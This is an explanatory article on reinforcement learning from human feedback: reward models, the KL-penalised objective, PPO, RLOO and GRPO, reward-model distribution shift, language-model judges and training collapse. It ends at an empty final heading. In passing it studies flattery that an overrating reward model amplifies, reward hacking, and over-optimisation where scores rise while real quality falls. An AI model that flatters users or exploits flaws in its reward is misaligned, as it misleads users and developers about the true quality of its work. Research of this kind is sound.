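# Known difficulties of tuning language models to preferences with reinforcement learning

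## How reinforcement learning from preferences works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model so that its answers come closer to what people prefer. People compare answers, a second model learns from the comparisons to score any answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm then changes the language model to make high-scoring answers more probable. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) credit Christiano and colleagues with popularising the present form of the method in 2017. Researchers applied it early on to simulated robots and Atari games, and then to summarising text. By the time ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022, it was the main part of the usual process for turning a raw language model into an assistant.

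Researchers call the language model being trained the *policy*. Given a prompt, it defines a probability distribution over possible answers, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A *completion* is one answer sampled from that distribution. The methods described below mainly turn a single score for a whole completion into small changes in the probabilities of its tokens.

### From demonstrations to a reward model

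Much later work copied or reacted to the recipe for InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, began with supervised fine-tuning. They hired about 40 contractors to write good answers by hand and trained GPT-3 to imitate such answers on about 13,000 prompts. The policy starts as a copy of the resulting model. A frozen copy serves as the *reference model*, from which the policy should not drift too far. The *reward model* usually starts as another copy, with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single number.

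For the second step, the contractors ranked four to nine completions for each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of K completions contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each prompt yielded 6 to 36 comparisons. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the data contained a good deal of disagreement even before training.

Turning comparisons into scores takes an assumption about how preferences arise. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives every completion a hidden score r and makes the probability that a person prefers completion y₁ to completion y₂ depend only on the difference between their scores:

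$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here x is the prompt and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two completions have scores of 1.2 and 0.4, the difference is 0.8 and the predicted probability that a person picks the first is 69%. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters φ so that the choices people actually made become as probable as possible. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write it, the loss to minimise is

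$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where y_w is the completion that won the comparison and y_l the one that lost. Only differences enter this loss. Adding the same constant to every score for a prompt changes nothing, so a score of 1.2 has no meaning by itself. Ouyang and colleagues settled the zero point by hand, shifting the scores so that the contractors' own demonstrations averaged 0.

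### The objective and its optimum

The third step is reinforcement learning. The policy generates completions, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm uses the scores to update the policy. For InstructGPT, this step used 31,000 prompts and no human labels. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out that this differs greatly from reinforcement learning in games or robotics. No environment responds to the policy's actions, an episode consists of one prompt and one completion, and the score applies to the completion as a whole. The policy also starts from a capable language model instead of from random parameters, so training can damage abilities it already has.

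The standard objective therefore has two parts:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The first part is the expected score. The second is a penalty on the *KL divergence*, the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over completions sampled from the policy. The divergence is zero when the policy and reference model agree exactly, and it grows as the policy puts more weight on completions that are improbable under the reference model. The *KL coefficient* β sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for including it. The reward model is accurate only near the kind of completion it was trained on, and without the penalty the policy may shrink to a few high-scoring answers. Casper and colleagues add that language models trained without it have often produced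 nonsense.

This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\;\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The best policy, π*, takes the reference model's probability for each completion, multiplies it by exp(reward/β), and divides by Z(x) so the probabilities add up to 1. To prove this, taking logarithms gives r = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z. Substituting this for the reward turns the objective into −β KL(π‖π*) + β log Z. The last term does not depend on the policy, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π*. Korbak and colleagues (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as a Bayesian update, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026), which applies the same result to agents, notes that the proof is mathematically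 the same as the one behind variational inference, a standard way of approximating probability distributions.

A completion with probability zero under the reference model therefore also has probability zero under the optimal policy, whatever its score. The value of β strongly affects how much the optimal policy favors higher-scoring completions. Suppose two completions are equally probable under the reference model and have scores of 1.2 and 0.4. At β = 1, the optimal policy produces the better one about 2.2 times as often as the other. At β = 0.1 the factor is about 3,000, and at β = 0.04 it is nearly 500 million. Coefficients between 0.01 and 0.1 are common, so with scores on this scale the optimal policy comes close to always giving the same answer to a prompt, though an actual training run may not reach that optimum.

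π* is impractical to compute directly because Z(x) is a sum over every possible completion. RLHF approaches π* by sampling completions. DPO, the method of Rafailov and colleagues, rearranges the formula so that Z(x) cancels, then trains the policy directly on preference pairs.

### The policy gradient and PPO

Sampling a token is a discrete choice, so one cannot differentiate the score with respect to the policy's parameters θ. Policy gradient methods work with the probability of the sample instead:

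$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

The algorithm samples a completion, finds the parameter change that would make it more probable, and takes a step in that direction in proportion to A. When A is the raw reward, the method is REINFORCE, the oldest of the family. Its steps are right on average but noisy. If all the rewards for a prompt are positive, the algorithm tries to raise the probability of every completion it samples, including the poor ones, and only the sizes of the steps distinguish good completions from bad. Subtracting a baseline, an estimate of the expected reward for that prompt, removes much of the noise. The average step stays the same as long as the baseline does not depend on the sampled completion. The reward minus the baseline is called the *advantage*.

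The algorithms differ mainly in where the baseline comes from. *Proximal policy optimization* (PPO), the algorithm of InstructGPT and most early recipes, gets it from a *critic*, a second trained network that predicts the reward still to come at each point in a completion. PPO treats each token as a separate action. The reward model's score arrives at the last token, and every token also carries its share of the KL penalty, −β log(π_θ/π_ref). The critic's predictions V then spread the credit. For the token at position t the algorithm computes

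$$\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad \hat{A}_t = \sum_{l\ge 0}\lambda^{l}\,\delta_{t+l}$$

where s_t is the text up to that point. If the critic's prediction rises from 0.3 to 0.6 after a token, and the KL penalty there is negligible, δ for that token is 0.3. The setting λ governs how much the advantage relies on the critic. At λ = 0 it uses only the critic's next prediction, which is steady but may be wrong; at λ = 1 it uses the whole reward that actually followed, minus the critic's prediction as a baseline. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, tried several values on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with a learned reward. The reward was highest at λ = 1 and fell steadily as λ went down, so in that setting the critic's smoothing cost more than it brought.

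Generating completions is expensive, and PPO takes several updates from each batch. After the first update the policy is no longer the one that produced the samples. The *importance ratio* corrects for this:

$$\rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

It is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it, and it starts at 1. Multiplying the advantage by the ratio gives something to maximise, but without a limit the optimiser could push ratios very far on the strength of a few samples. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, put the limit into the objective (the loss is the same expression with a minus sign):

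$$\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\Big]$$

When ε is 0.2, the objective for a token with an advantage of 0.7 rises with the ratio until the ratio reaches 1.2 and is flat from there, so making the token more probable brings no further gain. For a token with an advantage of −0.8, the objective goes flat once the ratio has fallen to 0.8. The minimum matters when an update has moved a token's probability in the wrong direction. If the second token has become more probable, with a ratio of 1.5, the unclipped value of −1.2 is lower than the clipped value of −0.96, so the minimum is the unclipped value and the gradient still lowers the token's probability.

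The original evidence for clipping came from training small, randomly initialized networks on seven simulated robotics tasks. On a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the best result, clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, while using neither clipping nor a penalty averaged −0.39, largely because of a very low score on one task. Language models may need clipping less. In the preference-tuning runs of Ahmadian and colleagues, clipping took effect less than 5% of the time, and switching it off made no meaningful difference. They attribute this to starting from a pretrained model, which already concentrates its probability on a few sensible tokens, so destructively large updates are rarer.

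A PPO run keeps four models in memory: the policy, the critic, the reference model and the reward model. Lambert estimates in *Lecture 4* of the course that accompanies his book that each takes about 14 gigabytes for a model of 7 billion parameters, or 56 gigabytes for all four, not counting the optimiser's memory.

### Baselines without a critic

Since every prompt can have several completions, the completions can serve as one another's baseline. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) samples K completions of a prompt, treats each as a single action, and compares its reward with the average of the others:

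$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big[R_i-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R_j\Big]\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$$

R is the score minus the KL penalty. Leaving a completion out of its own baseline keeps the estimate unbiased.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced, divides by the spread of the group as well:

$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

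Every token of completion i receives this same advantage, which then goes into PPO's clipped objective. GRPO averages the clipped terms over the tokens t of each completion, and then averages over the G completions:

$$\underset{i}{\mathrm{mean}}\;\underset{t}{\mathrm{mean}}\;\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\hat{A}_i\big)\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

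The KL penalty is a separate term here, no longer part of the reward. Shao and colleagues dropped the critic to save memory and because it is hard to train a critic that is accurate at every token when only the last token gets a score.

If the reward model scores four completions of one prompt at 1.2, 0.4, −0.3 and 0.7, and we ignore the KL penalty, the mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.54.

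| Completion | Score | Score minus mean | RLOO advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.93 | 1.29 |
| 2 | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.13 | −0.18 |
| 3 | −0.3 | −0.8 | −1.07 | −1.47 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.27 | 0.37 |

For the first completion, RLOO's baseline is the average of the other three scores (0.4, −0.3 and 0.7), which is 0.27, so the advantage is 1.2 − 0.27 = 0.93. The second completion has a positive score but still loses probability, because the other completions scored higher on average. RLOO's advantages are the deviations from the group mean times 4/3, a factor that approaches 1 as the group grows. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, it would produce exactly the same advantages if the scores were 0.57, 0.49, 0.42 and 0.52, where the differences are a tenth of the size. Small and possibly accidental differences in score therefore get full weight even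 when the reward model rates the completions almost equally.

Dropping the critic saves one model's worth of memory but requires more sampling. Shao and colleagues drew 64 completions per question, and Lambert notes that GRPO runs often use far more samples per prompt than earlier RLHF did, because GRPO calculates the advantage only by comparing completions within a group.

### The complaints of 2023

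Three 2023 papers set out most of the objections that people still raise. Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, listed "complexity, instability, and sensitivity to hyperparameters" and supported the list with runs on a 7-billion-parameter model. In their plain PPO run, the training loss settled and the reward rose, but human judges and GPT-4 saw no matching improvement in the answers. Rafailov and colleagues called RLHF "complex and often unstable" and objected to the need to train several models and to sample during training. Casper and colleagues covered much more, including the people who supply the comparisons. They also wrote that deep reinforcement learning is unstable, sensitive to its starting point and hard to reproduce, but for this they cited 2018 works on deep reinforcement learning in general.

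Put together, the complaints come to five difficulties:

1. The reward model must exist before the reinforcement learning can start, and whatever it gets wrong becomes part of the target.
2. The method has many settings, and the final result can differ a great deal between runs whose settings differ, which is *hyperparameter sensitivity*.
3. Runs can collapse: a disturbance grows within the run until the policy has lost its performance and does not regain it by itself, which is *instability*.
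4. No measurement during training reliably shows success, since the reward can keep rising while the quality it stands for falls (*over-optimization*).
5. Learning needs varied completions, because completions that all score the same give the algorithm nothing to compare.

These criticisms should be read with some caution, because two of the three groups were proposing remedies, one a modified PPO and the other DPO, and all three were writing about the models and software of 2023. A year later, Ahmadian and colleagues agreed that PPO takes a lot of computation and is hard to tune, but they attributed these problems to PPO rather than to reinforcement learning in general. In their experiments, a plain policy gradient method had a higher win rate (the share of head-to-head comparisons won) than PPO on every combination of model and dataset, by between 3.2% and 20.3%. Casper and colleagues classed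 the optimisation difficulties and loss of variety as "tractable" problems, which better methods could fix within RLHF. They classed other problems as "fundamental", including the exploitation of an imperfect reward model.

### Learned and verifiable rewards

The description so far assumed a learned reward, but for some tasks a program can do the scoring. A *verifiable reward* comes from a check such as running unit tests on code or comparing a final answer with the known solution. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) uses the typical form, which is 1 if the answer is equivalent to the reference answer and 0 otherwise. Much of the research on collapse, settings and variety in 2025 and 2026 used such rewards because they take little compute and success is easy to measure.

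Reinforcement learning from preferences uses the same optimisers as reinforcement learning from checked answers, so it is easy to confuse the choice of optimiser with the choice of reward. The two choices are independent. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), for example, introduces GRPO as a method that requires no estimated reward model, but GRPO removes the critic, not the reward model. The algorithm that Shao and colleagues published takes a reward model as one of its inputs. They trained theirs on labels that came from checking answers, so that first use of GRPO lay somewhere between the two kinds of reinforcement learning.

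Findings about the optimiser should carry over from one kind of reward to the other. The importance ratio, the clipping and the averaging over tokens work the same way wherever the score comes from, and a fault in any of them can spoil a run with either kind of reward. This argument is based on how the optimiser works, and it has several limits.

The first difference is that a learned reward becomes less reliable as the policy changes, because the reward model was trained on completions from an earlier policy. A checker can be wrong too (faulty code sometimes passes its tests), but a comparison with a known answer does not get worse because the policy has changed. Training with a verifiable reward can therefore run for a long time without the over-optimization that a learned reward would produce. Another difference is the KL penalty. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which trains a model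 to use tools in mathematics with a rule-based checker, omits it. Without the penalty, a run is not kept close to the reference model and optimizes a different objective from the one above, so its stability or instability is weak evidence about preference tuning.

Learned scores are also distributed differently from rewards of 0 and 1. With 0/1 rewards, the completions in a group are often all right or all wrong, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. Learned scores rarely tie exactly, but tiny differences between them can count as much as large ones, as in the table's example. The kind of variety that matters is different too. A mathematics problem usually has one right answer and several routes to it, whereas a request for a poem or for advice has many good answers, and a policy that always gives the same one has lost that variety even if its average score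 is high.

In practice, developers use both preference data and verifiable rewards. Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe from 2024, tunes on about a million preference pairs and then runs reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards on roughly 10,000 prompts. The last training stage of DeepSeek R1, a 2025 reasoning model, combines verifiable rewards on reasoning problems with reward models for general preferences. Lambert writes that by 2026 several developers were training separate specialist models with extensive reinforcement learning and then distilling them into one model.

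## What follows from training a reward model first

In the basic recipe, developers train the reward model, freeze it, and then start the reinforcement learning. From then on, the policy receives only the reward model's scores and no further human feedback, so a preference that the reward model failed to learn cannot influence training.

The optimal policy multiplies each completion's reference probability by exp(reward/β), so errors in the reward model affect how often it produces each answer. If the reward model gives a correct answer and a wrong one the same score, the optimal policy produces them in the same proportion as the reference model did, even if people strongly prefer the correct one. If the reward model overrates an answer by 0.2, the optimal policy produces that answer about 7 times too often relative to the others at β = 0.1, and about 150 times too often at β = 0.04. These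 errors do not average out even if the reward model underrates as many answers as it overrates, because optimisation moves probability towards the overrated ones.

### How the policy moves away from the comparisons

Training the reward model first also makes it less reliable as the policy trains. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of the reference model's answers opens by flattering the user, and that the reward model scores these answers 0.8 higher than the others. At β = 0.1, that difference multiplies their relative probability by about 3,000, so flattering answers make up 75% of the optimal policy's output. If people compared 10,000 pairs of the reference model's answers to train the reward model, only about 20 of the 20,000 answers they read were flattering. The reward model therefore scores most of the policy's output on the basis of about 20 examples.

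More comparisons of the same kind would help with this example, but they do not remove the problem in general. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, work through the reason. People compare completions from the starting policy π₁. With unlimited comparisons, training finds the parameters φ° that fit preferences best on completions from π₁. After some updates the completions come from a different policy, πᵢ, and the parameters that would now serve best are φ*, the best fit on completions from πᵢ. By definition,

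$$\mathcal{L}^{\pi_i}(\phi^{\circ})\;\ge\;\mathcal{L}^{\pi_i}(\phi^{*})$$

where the loss is the usual reward-model loss, averaged over the new policy's completions. The two sides are generally equal only at the first update. The less accurate scores go into the advantages and from there into the policy gradient, so the run can settle on the wrong policy even with unlimited comparisons and unlimited training. The argument assumes that no setting of the reward model's parameters reproduces human preferences exactly. If one did, it would be the best fit for the old and the new completions alike. The prompts can shift too: *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) treats the prompts that people labelled and the prompts on which the policy is later judged as two separate distributions.

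Ackermann and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no new labels. They retrain the reward model on the old comparisons but give more weight to pairs that the current policy would be likely to produce:

$$w=\frac{\pi_i(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_i(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_1(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_1(y_l\mid x)}$$

The probability that a person prefers one completion to the other is the same under both policies, so it cancels. On a summarisation task with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, the method raised the win rate against reference summaries from 62.9% with ordinary PPO to 73.6%, averaged over three random seeds. On a chatbot task the gains were about 3 points, with one seed each. On both tasks, a larger reward model, rather than people, supplied the comparisons and judged the results.

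It is less clear that the corrected reward model caused the improvement. Raw weights of this kind vary enormously, so the researchers raised them to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of one million into about 1.01. They also changed the KL penalty to keep the policy near its latest version instead of the starting model. In a single-seed test, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5% with the old reward model. The full method reached 68.6% after one retraining and 71.7% after two. Lowering β in ordinary PPO also helped, but did not match it.

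### Fresh comparisons in rounds

Reweighting cannot add information about kinds of answers that nobody compared. A more direct remedy is to sample completions from the current policy, ask people to compare them, and retrain the reward model. Anthropic did this in its 2022 work on a helpful and harmless assistant, updating the reward model and the policy about once a week. Meta collected comparisons in weekly batches for Llama 2 in 2023. It used its latest chat models to write the answers because a reward model could quickly lose accuracy on answers from a newer version.

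*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) distinguishes several training schedules. In *offline* training, the starting policy writes all the answers that are compared. *Periodic* training collects comparisons in rounds, here of 25,600 each. After each round, a new reward model and a new policy are trained on everything collected so far, and the new policy writes the next round's answers. According to the paper, shorter rounds improve more on offline training but require more retraining. *Online* training avoids starting over by adjusting the reward model and policy slightly after every 64 comparisons.

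With a Gemma model of 9 billion parameters, the paper's best online algorithm needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match offline training on 200,000. The algorithm also estimates how uncertain the reward model is and picks pairs of answers whose comparison would be informative, so fresh comparisons alone do not explain the tenfold reduction. A reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro simulated the choices and also measured the win rates, so no people took part. The paper's projection of a thousandfold reduction at a million comparisons is extrapolated from these runs.

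Collection in rounds is now ordinary practice. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the pipeline in production as an ongoing process in which developers keep updating the preference data and reward models. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, document one such process at Meta, which took the characters in its social chat products through 15 versions between January 2024 and September 2025. In each cycle, the team

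- deployed the current model and sampled conversations from its users and from internal testers;
- had annotators compare alternative replies, and discarded pairs that differed too much in length or number of emojis, so that the reward model would not learn to score those features;
- trained new reward models, starting from Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters;
- trained the next chat model with supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, and tested candidates before deployment.

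Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased user engagement in week-long controlled trials, by as much as 19.4% on a measure of engagement depth. This shows that a team can keep the cycle going for well over a year with continued gains. It is weaker evidence that refreshing the reward model helps, because Nie and colleagues changed the data, reward models and policy together and had no version that kept an old reward model. Engagement is also a different goal from correct or useful answers.

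### Accuracy, robustness and usefulness as a teacher

Retraining a reward model is worthwhile only if the new one is better, which can mean different things. *Accuracy on held-out pairs* is the share of unseen comparisons that the reward model orders as people did, when the completions resemble its training data. *Robustness* is how well this accuracy is maintained on unfamiliar completions, such as those from a policy that has changed. *Usefulness for training* is how much a policy trained on the reward model's scores improves by the standard people care about.

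*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) showed that a more accurate reward model is not necessarily more useful for training. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while the policy gradient depends on the gaps between them. If the gaps between a prompt's scores shrink to a tenth of their size, the order and the accuracy stay the same, but every advantage that RLOO computes for that prompt also shrinks to a tenth.

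Tuning is slow when the *reward variance*, the variance of the scores over completions that the policy is likely to produce, is low. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the average reward variance to the power −1/3, because the gradient approaches zero as the variance does. If the variance is 100 times smaller, the minimum time is about 4.6 times longer, however accurate the reward model is.

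To test this, they used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as a stand-in for true human preferences. They relabeled a public preference dataset, UltraFeedback, with ArmoRM and trained five reward models that differed in how many of their comparisons came from the policy's own completions. They made a sixth by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. With each of these reward models, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy three times, using RLOO for six passes through the prompts each time.

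| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's completions | Accuracy on UltraFeedback completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's completions only | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback completions only | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

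The squeezed version was accurate on every pair but raised the true reward much more slowly than the less accurate models. In the first couple of passes, training with a learned reward model even raised the true reward more than training with ArmoRM's own scores. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback completions. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94.

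The negative figure does not mean that accuracy is harmful. The correlations rest on a handful of reward models, including the squeezed one, which the researchers built to combine perfect accuracy with low variance. Their results also concern how quickly the true reward rises. With longer training on a learned reward model, the true reward levelled off earlier and could fall, and accurate reward models generally reached a given true reward with less drift from the starting policy. The effect of low variance also depends on the optimiser, since GRPO rescales the scores within each group and would undo a uniform squeeze of one prompt's scores.

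The table also shows a lack of robustness. Of the five trained reward models, the one with the highest accuracy on UltraFeedback completions ordered only 58.7% of the policy's own pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Razin and colleagues found that reward models like this trained policies poorly and tended to lead to reward hacking, in which the policy exploits errors in the scores. High variance is not sufficient either. When they trained several Pythia and Llama policies on four public reward models, the same reward model always had the highest variance and produced the largest rise in its own score, but it was inaccurate and the true reward did not rise to match. Which of the four worked best depended on the policy.

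### What benchmark scores predict

Developers usually choose among reward models by benchmark accuracy. Early evidence did not support this practice. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the strongest reward models, higher scores on RewardBench, then the standard benchmark, correlated with worse results after preference tuning.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench. For most of its 1,865 prompts, the reward model must score the one good completion above three bad ones, so guessing scores 25%. The paper also compares benchmark scores with performance in two uses of a reward model. One is *best-of-N sampling*, in which a fixed language model writes several completions and the reward model selects one. Across 113 reward models choosing among 16 completions, the benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with the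 performance of the selected completions.

PPO training gave a different result. Malik and colleagues ran it with 17 reward models, starting each run from the same supervised version of Tülu 3 with 8 billion parameters, which averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before PPO.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Policy's average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built from a Tülu model, matching prompts | 9 | 50–69 | 59.5–60.7 |
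| Built from a Tülu model, poor by design | 3 | 6–42 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built from a Tülu model, different prompts | 2 | 66–67 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built from a Llama Instruct model | 3 | 69–73 | 54.5–56.4 |

The benchmark identified the bad reward models but gave almost no information about the rest. Among the nine in the first row, the best policy came from a reward model that scored only 56. The three highest-scoring reward models overall barely improved the policy, and a weaker KL penalty did not close the gap. Malik and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between the policy and the model used to build the reward model. The results in the rows with different prompts and different lineage are what one would expect from distribution shift, but all 17 runs used the same policy, so they don't show how large the effect is with others. The researchers advise developers to apply the recipe of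 a high-scoring reward model to their own policy instead of downloading the reward model.

Newer work has looked for measurements that better predict how a trained policy will turn out. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied judges, which are language models that write out their reasons before naming the better of two answers. Two judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, differed by less than one point on each of three benchmarks. The researchers then trained the same policy, Qwen3-8B, with each judge as the reward. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy improved with Qwen3-14B and deteriorated badly with RRM-32B.

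The judges differed in how often they reached the right verdict for a bad reason. In one example, a user says a presentation went terribly, and a judge correctly prefers the sympathetic answer but cites the answer's bulleted list as the reason. On one benchmark, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts had unsound reasons, against 40% for Qwen3-14B. Plain accuracy correlated with the trained policy's quality at only 0.22 to 0.38, depending on the benchmark, while the share of verdicts with both the right answer and sound reasons correlated with it at 0.92 to 0.96.

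Those figures come from a small set of judges, several of them the researchers' own, whose accuracies varied too little to predict much. Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference reasons and decided which reasons matched them. The controlled comparison of two judges is stronger evidence than the correlations. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) also claims that its benchmark for individual users' preferences predicts both best-of-N and PPO results better than existing benchmarks do.

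### The case for a separate reward model

The main advantage of training a reward model first is that it gets more use out of scarce comparisons. People can compare a few tens of thousands of answers, but a reward model trained on those comparisons can score any number of new ones. In the online algorithm of Asghari and colleagues, the policy writes sixteen completions for each prompt, and a simulated person compares two of them. The reward model scores all sixteen, and the policy also trains on the best and worst, which nobody compared. When the researchers updated the policy directly from the choices, without a reward model, even their best version did much worse than the algorithm with one, though it still improved on offline training.

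The advantage seems to depend on having enough comparisons to train a decent reward model. In experiments by Ackermann and colleagues, PPO did worse than methods that learn directly from preference pairs, such as DPO, when there were few comparisons, and better when there were many. They tested only one small model with one seed, so the result gives little idea of where the crossover lies for larger models.

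Developers can also test a separate reward model quickly. Malik and colleagues needed about eight minutes to run their benchmark on a typical reward model of 8 billion parameters, while each PPO run took two days on 16 GPUs. The benchmark did little to distinguish between adequate reward models, so such a test is best used to reject bad ones. Developers can make it more informative by checking the reward model on completions sampled from the policy they are tuning. After a bad run, they can see which answers scored highly and retrain the reward model without discarding the policy.

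### Judges and written rubrics

In 2025 and 2026, developers increasingly replaced the trained scorer with a language-model judge, often guided by a *rubric*, a written list of criteria for a good answer. This can greatly shorten the first stage. Lai and colleagues used Qwen3-8B, without further training, to judge a policy that started from the same model. The policy's average over eight benchmarks rose from 53.9 to 58.1, mostly because its conversation improved, while its results in mathematics and science stayed level or fell slightly. A developer can also change what such a judge rewards by editing an instruction instead of collecting new comparisons.

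The policy still learns only what the reward expresses. A quality that the rubric omits earns no reward unless the judge happens to favour it, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that AI feedback may carry over the judge's biases. Developers can also make new mistakes in choosing the rubric, the prompt, the thresholds and the way of combining several scores. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) points out that these are all part of the reward function, and recommends that developers record them along with the model.

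Judges often need training too, so there is again a model to train before the policy. Lai and colleagues found that rewarding Qwen3-14B for correct verdicts raised its accuracy on one benchmark from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of its correct verdicts that had unsound reasons also rose, from 40.0% to 46.9%. When they rewarded only correct verdicts with sound reasons, that share fell to 29.2%, and a policy trained with the resulting judge averaged 61.7, compared with 59.4 for a policy trained with the judge rewarded on verdicts alone. To get this improvement, they needed a stronger model to write reference reasons for every training comparison.

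Distribution shift affects an untrained judge somewhat differently. The judge has not been fitted to an older policy's answers, so the argument of Ackermann and colleagues does not apply to it directly, but it can still misjudge kinds of answers that only the new policy produces. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) tested for this with a judge whose stated probabilities of correctness had first been calibrated. The judge scored a small policy, Qwen3-1.7B, on problems with an answer key. The judge never saw the key, but the researchers used it to check the reward on all 25,600 completions of each run. Over 100 training steps, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy, with no sign that the policy had found answers the judge overrated. The result is encouraging for short runs on tasks where an answer is either right or wrong. Advice and creative writing have no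 answer key, so the same check would require new human comparisons.

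## Why a training run collapses

Even with a good reward model, reinforcement learning can be unstable in the strict sense, meaning that a failure develops within a single run. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) tuned a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model using PPO and a learned reward. Partway through some runs, the policy suddenly began refusing prompts or stopping mid-sentence, the reward dropped, and the run never recovered.

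Three other problems look similar, and researchers often use the same words for them.

*Hyperparameter sensitivity*, a difference in results between runs with different settings, can be large without any collapse. In *R3L*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model with GRPO on mathematics problems with checkable answers. They varied the number of training steps between updates to the copy of the policy that writes the completions. None of these runs collapsed, but the average reward on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was 0.474 with an update after every step and 0.712 with an update after every 20 steps.

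*Run-to-run variance* is the difference in results between runs with the same settings but different random seeds. In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B twice with GRPO and the same verifiable reward, which included a bonus for short correct answers. One run ended at 84.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and the other at 59.6%. The second run had collapsed, so the variance here came from instability that only one seed triggered.

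In *over-optimization*, the optimiser works correctly but its target is flawed. One example is the plain PPO run of Zheng and colleagues, in which the learned reward rose while judges saw no improvement, although they called it "pattern collapse" and discussed it as instability. In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a related failure with verifiable rewards when they trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with DAPO, a variant of GRPO without a KL penalty. The share of correct answers in training rose steadily, while accuracy on AIME 2024 competition problems rose and then fell. The policy had learned ways of solving the training problems that did not carry over to new ones.

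### What a collapse looks like in the logs

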